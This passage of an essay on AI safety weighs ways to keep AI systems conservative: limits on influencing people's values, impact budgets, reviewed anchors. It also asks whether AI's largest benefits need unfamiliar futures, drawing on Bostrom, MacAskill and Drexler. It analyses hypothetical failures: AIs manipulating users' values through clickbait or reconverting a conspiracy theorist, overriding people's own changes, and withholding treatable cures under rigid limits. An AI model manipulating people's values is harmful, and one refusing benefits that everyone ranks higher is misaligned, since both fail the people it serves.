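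A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait brings in clicks immediately, and only an AI that plans further ahead takes account of the later loss of trust.

Judging everything by Bob's initial values doesn't solve the problem either. If he was a conspiracy theorist when the designers measured his values, the AI keeps him one, and if he recovers, it converts him back. Measuring again may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same. Initial values can even lead an AI to make someone miserable. If Derek's greatest ambition at the start is to be a poet, the AI encourages him to become one, and keeps encouraging him after he finds that he hates the life.

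Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person's values would have developed without the AI. They consider several limits based on this comparison:

| Limit on the AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| It judges outcomes by the values the person would have had without it | It may still change the person's values, and can't help them to better ones |
| The person's values must develop just as they would have without it | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
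| Every version of the person that could come about must rate its behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

The last limit resembles inertia, but it uses a person's possible selves instead of the admissible value functions. It would have protected Bob, because the original Bob objects. On the number line, the original version of B would stop the AI from going past 2 however much people had adapted, but not from going past 1, because the comparison is with doing nothing. The limit also gives a veto to possible selves who may never exist. If a health coach could conceivably produce an Alice who hated exercise, that Alice could block good advice to the real one.

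Some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence people. The numbers in Bob's case could also describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves the rest. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that even knowing exactly what people would want at every stage isn't enough to determine which changes in their values are legitimate. Someone has to make that judgment or accept an AI that often does nothing.

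### Many systems, and none

Many AIs can together move the world far from its original state even if each moves it only slightly. Suppose thirty companies each run an AI that may move the world by at most 0.1. If all thirty push in the same direction, the world ends up 3 from where it started. Comparing this world with one in which a given AI never acted won't reveal the total change, because the other twenty-nine still acted in that world. Armstrong and Levinstein's plan for deflecting the asteroid relied on the same fact.

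Effects on people's values can add up in the same way. If thirty recommendation systems each make people slightly more anxious, every company's estimate of how people would have developed without its system already includes the anxiety caused by the others. Effects also don't always add. Bleach and ammonia are each safe for cleaning a floor, but together they give off a toxic gas.

The world can also drift without AI. People might invent copied minds themselves and move the world to 1.5. An AI with a fixed anchor would then have a reason to undo their work, much as the AI in Krakovna and colleagues' restaurant example had a reason to take away the customer's sushi. An AI that had to stay in the settled range would be stuck at 1.5, as an AI with inertia gets stuck at 1.9, and couldn't go back to 1. It could prevent this only by stopping people from moving the world there, which would mean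 governing them.

### What the remedies cost

The table assumes that people's values adapt as before, that one AI does all the moving, and that it moves in steps of 0.1.

| Remedy | Where the AI stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 1 from the original state | 1 | It blocks changes that everyone later wants |
| A total budget of 1 for all its moves | 1, or sooner if it ever turns back | It may leave nothing for an emergency |
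| Approval of each step by original and current judges | 1 | The original judges keep a veto forever |
| A fixed limit that people review every ten steps | Wherever a review refuses to move the limit | The reviewers may have adapted too |

A fixed anchor goes out of date. If someone had set one in 1800, electric light and votes for women would both count as departures, and the limit would now mostly block things that people agree about. The designers would have to accept this to get a limit that adaptation cannot loosen.

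A total budget has the advantage that it can count only the AI's actions and leave people free to change the world themselves. Budgets and penalties are closely related, since Lindner and colleagues point out that a weighted penalty can be read as implying a constraint. But they aren't always interchangeable. When the penalty grew in proportion to distance, no weight made the AI stop at 1, but a budget of 1 does. It is also hard to decide what a budget should count. If every move counts, an AI that builds a dam, finds that it kills the fish and removes it has used its budget twice, and may leave the next bad dam standing. If only the net change counts, the AI can offset one change by reversing another, including a good one. And an AI that has used up its budget on conveniences can't respond to an epidemic, so designers would have to keep some in reserve.

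Thirty AIs could share a budget of 1, but each would get only about 0.03. Someone would also have to decide which AIs most deserved the budget and find the unregistered ones.

Requiring approval from earlier judges protects people from changes that only their altered selves would welcome, but it also ties them to views they may have had good reason to abandon. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her AI to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order some. When a whole society changes, the earlier judges may be dead, so the AI would have to consult a record or model of their values, and neither would be reliable about things they had never thought of.

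Designers could stop consulting older judges, for example by asking only today's people and those from ten steps ago. This slows drift but doesn't stop it. If values adapt as before, the AI reaches 3 in fifty steps instead of thirty.

Regular reviews have the same weakness if they become a formality. If people move the limit forward by 1 every ten steps, the world still reaches 3 after thirty steps. Alexander describes deciding at midnight to play a computer game for ten more minutes, then deciding the same thing at 12:10. His remedy is to treat the choice at midnight as one between stopping now and probably playing all night. Reviewers could likewise look at the whole distance from the first anchor, not just the latest stretch, and ask whether they would accept many more moves like this one. They could also consult communities that had never used the AI, whose values would give a rough idea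 of how everyone's might have developed without it. Those communities would have to go without the AI's benefits, though.

A fixed limit with reviews of this kind seems the best of the four, because it lets people correct an outdated anchor and makes them do it openly. But the AI has to wait until the next review to take any step beyond the limit, even one that everybody would approve.

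## Do the largest benefits of AI require unfamiliar outcomes?

A limit that people review only occasionally delays every benefit beyond it, and how much the delay matters depends on the benefit. Some benefits serve ends people already have by means they already use, such as taking an existing measles vaccine to villages that lack it. Others serve familiar ends by new means, such as a drug that an AI finds by a process nobody can follow. There are also new ends, such as settling other planets, living for a thousand years or creating digital minds.

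### A vaccine, a drug and a planet

Delivering the vaccine causes little trouble for most conservative methods. Health workers do it already, the vaccine is clearly a medicine, and delivering it scores well under every admissible value function. Only an impact penalty measured from the starting state discourages it, because the drop in measles cases is a change from that state.

Suppose the drug is unlike any known medicine, but trials show that it cures a painful disease. An AI that imitates chemists will almost never make it. If chemists would try the molecule once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer that keeps the best 1% of their actions will try it at most once in ten billion. A conservative concept of medicine also excludes the drug, or at least leads the AI to ask first. But if the AI relies on value models and they agree about the cure, it can go ahead, because the models score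 the patients' recovery rather than the chemistry.

Suppose an AI could settle a lifeless planet with a billion happy people. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out that on some moral views a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock, while on some environmentalist views the only good outcome might be to keep most of the universe as a nature reserve. If value functions of both kinds are admissible, they rank settling the planet differently, so an AI that abstains in such cases will leave the planet alone.

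| Method | Existing vaccine | Drug made by an unknown process | Settling a planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty from the starting state | Discourages it | Discourages it | Discourages it |
| Quantilizer that imitates people | Allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Conservative concept of medicine | Allows it | Blocks it or asks first | Doesn't apply |
| Abstention with the default trigger | Allows it | Allows it once trials succeed | Blocks it |

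Of these methods, only abstention allows the drug and blocks the planet.

### When only the means are new

Mathematics is the easiest case of AI reaching a familiar goal by new means. *Import AI 445* (Clark, February 2026) reported that AI systems had solved frontier mathematics proofs. People can disagree about how important a problem was or how much of the work an AI did, but neither affects whether the proof is correct. Mathematicians can check each step of a proof even if the process that found it was strange.

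Nobody can check a drug in this way. Doctors have to test it on patients, and even a large trial can miss something. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 5% chance of containing no case of it. For a new kind of drug, chemists also lack evidence from similar molecules. These are good reasons for caution, but the problem is noise in estimates of the drug's effects. Larger trials and longer follow-up would address it better than a permanent ban on new kinds of drug, which would also give up their benefits.

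The need for trials also limits how fast the benefits can arrive. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024), who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the central forecast that powerful AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). The forecast starts when powerful AI arrives, so two years after the essay it is still too early to know whether he was right. Success in mathematics is weak evidence for the forecast, because proofs don't need clinical trials. Suppose every new drug needs eight years of trials. If an AI designed a hundred drugs on its first day, none would be in use until year eight, and a drug that depended on the results of those trials would take until year sixteen.

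In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likewise doubts that AI systems just short of human generality would quickly reduce death rates, because treatments have to pass trials and then reach people worldwide.

The goals in Amodei's forecast are familiar, though. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers, and quotes Amodei's claim that biology can "directly and unambiguously improve the quality of human life". Taken one at a time, these advances are among the clearest examples of outcomes that people already agree are good.

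### Where enough cures would lead

A commenter on Alexander's essay at Slate Star Codex suggested that a conservative AI should ignore the extremes and "make things like the center, only more so". Healthy life is as central as anything people value, but enough of it would make the world very unfamiliar. Bostrom calculates that if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, people would live about 1,400 years on average.

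Life expectancy is now about 73. At that life expectancy, a town with a steady population of 14,000 has about 190 births a year, and about a quarter of its residents are under 18. With a life expectancy of 1,400, the same town would have 10 births a year, and only about one resident in 80 would be under 18. If births stayed at 190 a year, the town would eventually have about 19 times as many people.

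People might well disagree about which of these towns is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the "total view", on which the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and other views that also give weight to the average. On the total view, the larger town is better if its people are nearly as happy, while the smaller one may be better on a view that gives most weight to the average. Both towns could still be better on either view than a town where people die of cancer at 60, so each would be a settled improvement on the present even though the choice between them is unsettled. The two towns would lie between 1 and 2 on the number line, where value functions A and B agree up to 1 and conflict beyond it.

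An AI could avoid this only by withholding cures. If it refused to let average life expectancy go above 100, it would eventually have to let a patient die of a disease it could treat, even though every admissible function might rank treating that patient higher.

Prosperity has a similar effect. Almost everyone agrees that poverty is bad, but if machines produce everything cheaply enough to end it, they may also end most paid work. Some people would be glad to stop working, and others would lose their sense of purpose. Many retired people live well without a job, so life without work is familiar for one person and even for a retirement village, but nobody has lived in a whole country where most people have no job and children grow up without expecting ever to be needed. An AI could give everyone an income and let them choose whether to work, but if a machine could do a job for a few pence,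 the wage would in effect be a gift, and a worker might not find the same meaning in the job.

### How much value lies far away?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives people forgo by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that advanced technology could use each star to run 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could exist at once is then

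10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for every second. Even with no simulated minds and only ten billion biological people around each star, each second of delay means more than 10¹³ fewer lives.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much of the value of the best feasible future an ordinary good future would achieve. On their scale, a future has half the value of the best one if it is as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best one and extinction. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with a restored Earth, no war and little animal suffering.

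On views where value grows in proportion to resources, this utopia achieves almost none of the possible value. Civilization could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

A future can also lose most of its value because of one flaw. In a simple model, a future's value is the product of several factors, each scored from 0 to 1, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity. With five factors, a future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.82, but its value is only 0.1. If the scores are independent and every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average value of a future is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03.

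This model gives little support to an AI that makes bold changes. If a great future requires getting many separate questions right, an AI that keeps outcomes close to the present gives up most of the possible value, but one that guesses at a very different future will probably miss that value too. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that often no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

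Views on which value is proportional to resources also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia limited to the solar system. On the figures above, it is more than 100,000 times better. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical, but argue that most views on which value has an upper limit are also hard to satisfy. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilizations, humanity's part is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to its resources. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately, a very small share of bad things can prevent a future from achieving most of the possible value.

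Their analysis covers only moral views that rank every pair of prospects, and they say that some views don't. This limitation matters a lot if human values are unsettled. On the number line, outcome 1 has a third of the best possible score under A but is the best outcome under B. If the line ran to 1,000 instead of 3, outcome 1 would have a thousandth of the best score under A and still be the best under B. The claim that most attainable value lies far away is therefore true under A and false under B. The claim shows how much A's supporters would lose if the AI stopped at 1, but it can't show that B is wrong.

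A small fraction of an enormous value can also be very good. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a defender of the essays warns against thinking of a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value as barren. The present world without its pain might have even less value than that, and most people would be delighted to live in it.

### Gains that nearly everyone would accept

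The engineer Eric Drexler is more hopeful. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he looks for futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present, which he calls Pareto-preferred. He expects AI to increase people's resources enormously, perhaps a thousandfold, and argues that people would then have much less reason to fight over how to divide them.

His argument assumes that benefit grows with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same benefit. Suppose two countries start with half a unit of resources each.

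| Total after growth | Gain from an equal share | Gain from taking 90% | Gain from being left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 units | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

Suppose two countries start with equal resources, and each doubling of a country's resources benefits it by the same amount. If total resources grow by half, a country that takes 90% of the total benefits more than twice as much as it would from an equal split, and leaves the other worse off than before. If total resources grow a thousandfold, taking 90% adds less than a tenth to its benefit. Now suppose that trying to take 90% might start a conflict in which neither country gains anything. The attempt is worthwhile on average only if the chance of conflict is below about 59% with the smaller growth, or about 8% with the larger.

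Some of the gains Drexler describes are close to familiar life, such as solar power cheap enough to use for removing carbon from the air. He also describes a less familiar world in which billionaires could remain the richest and build starships, while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. Everyone in that world would be richer, but few people today could say with confidence what living there would be like.

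AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a later version of the argument, sets aside the "deep disruptions of human affairs" that great technological power seems certain to bring. It also acknowledges that some people value having power over other people, which more resources can't give to everyone. The model therefore shows that everyone could have more, but not that everyone would prefer the new world as a whole.

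Drexler and the *Better Futures* essays differ partly over how value grows with resources, a question that facts about AI don't settle. If value grows logarithmically, a second thousandfold increase in resources is worth as much as the first, which already does a great deal for everyone. If value grows in proportion to resources, the second increase is worth a thousand times as much. People who think mainly about the needs of those now alive will find logarithmic growth more natural, while people who count every life that could exist will tend to prefer proportional growth.

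### Delay and permanent refusal

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of never settling space matters more than settling it sooner, even though he estimated that each second of delay loses 10²⁹ potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. On his estimate, someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce that risk by one percentage point. A fifty-year delay would lose only about one part in 20 million of the potential lives.

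Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction. By that standard, an AI that kept people forever within the range where human values are settled would cause an existential catastrophe, even if life there were pleasant.

For people now alive, delay costs much more. Bostrom's 2026 paper looks only at their interests and asks whether they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He assumes that they have about 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if its launch succeeded. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases their life expectancy when

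(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to 33%. Most of the extreme tolerance for risk therefore comes from lives of a length nobody has experienced. People who aren't sure what a 1,400-year life is worth have less reason to gamble for one.

The first calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years, though it can be much longer if the risk starts high and falls slowly. He especially favours a short pause once the system exists and researchers can test it. Such a pause would help with errors in the system, but it would give people little time to decide what copied minds are worth, a question the paper deliberately leaves out.

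Delay also affects people unequally. About 170,000 people die every day, and for someone with ten years to live, a fifty-year delay is the same as permanent refusal. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

But familiar benefits can reduce what people lose by waiting for unfamiliar ones. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. If limited AI systems could produce it sooner, designers would have a strong reason to work on it first and leave copied minds and other planets for later.

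### Rivals who accept no limit

A limit restrains only the AIs that have it. If one company's AI stops at 1 and a rival's AI takes the world to 3, the first company has given up its influence without keeping the world at 1. Steiner describes a version of this problem in *Goodhart*. He thinks an AI that imitated human reasoning would be fairly good at avoiding extremes, but worries that designers might have to choose between keeping its reasoning human and keeping it competitive.

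Bostrom lists ways in which a pause in AI development could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security might move it from civilian to military laboratories. If governments built a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause, the world might become more totalitarian. This last danger is a problem for conservatives, because a worldwide authority that watched every computer would be unfamiliar too, and many people would hate it. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. He adds that calls for a pause could do good, for instance by increasing funding for safety work.

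Competition puts the most pressure on limits on new methods, and good testing can often replace those limits. A drug company that refuses all new methods will soon lose patients to one that accepts them. A company that refuses to make copied minds may lose little at first, unless the copies turn out to be cheap workers.

Space is different because there may be a large reward for arriving first. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that civilization will capture essentially all the resources it will ever have during the first periods of settlement. If the law lets whoever arrives first keep what they find, a country that waits for people's values to settle could end up with nothing. Drexler's argument suggests that rivals could do well by agreeing on shares beforehand, since a reasonable share of such a large total is worth nearly as much to each rival as the whole. They would have to agree before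 anyone had a decisive lead.

### Widening the range in stages

MacAskill doubts that anyone can yet say where such a future should end up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued against aiming at one particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could make their mistakes permanent.

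MacAskill proposes aiming for a waypoint instead, an idea from his *Better Futures* series that Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) is named after. At this waypoint, as he describes it, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures are still possible, and people make major decisions carefully. A settled range with a movable limit could be part of such a society. An AI would begin inside the range, people would try something new on a small scale, and they would move the limit only after judging the results.

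This would work fairly well for longer lives, because volunteers could take a treatment first and everyone else could see how it affected them. The main difficulty is that the evidence would arrive slowly, since nobody can find out what it is like to grow up among 150-year-olds until people have lived that long.

Copied minds are much harder to test, because the first trial creates the beings whose status is in dispute, and ending it might mean killing them. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn against giving digital beings too few rights, but also describe how full voting rights could let these beings take control of society. Suppose a trial begins with a thousand copies, each copy can vote on whether to continue, and their number doubles every year. After 23 years there would be more than 8 billion copies, about as many as there are people now. If the copies can't vote, humans would make every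 decision for beings who may be persons. People would have to choose between these rules before the trial, when they know least about copied minds.

In space, a small trial can have large consequences. A research station on another planet changes very little, but if building it gives its owners a claim to the planet, that claim already settles part of the question the trial was meant to investigate. People could avoid this by allowing the station but forbidding the claim.

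One reason the limit could move is that a question has become settled. For example, after a century of longer lives, people who began with opposite views of a life-extending treatment might all come to think it was good. Because people can get used to almost anything, their agreement counts for more if they could have refused the treatment, if some communities went without it, and if the AI didn't choose which facts they saw. A review panel's approval is also weak evidence if the panel has never rejected a proposal.

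The other reason is that people decide to go ahead while they still disagree. A 60% to 40% vote to settle planets doesn't show that settlement is better. It can still be legitimate if the procedure is fair, but then the losing side needs protection. Protecting people who object to longer lives is fairly easy because they can refuse the treatment, though they will still live among people who took it. Protection is harder with planets, because the same planet can't be both a city and an untouched reserve. Voters could settle some planets and preserve others, which would satisfy some environmentalists but not those who think any widespread settlement of space is a catastrophe.
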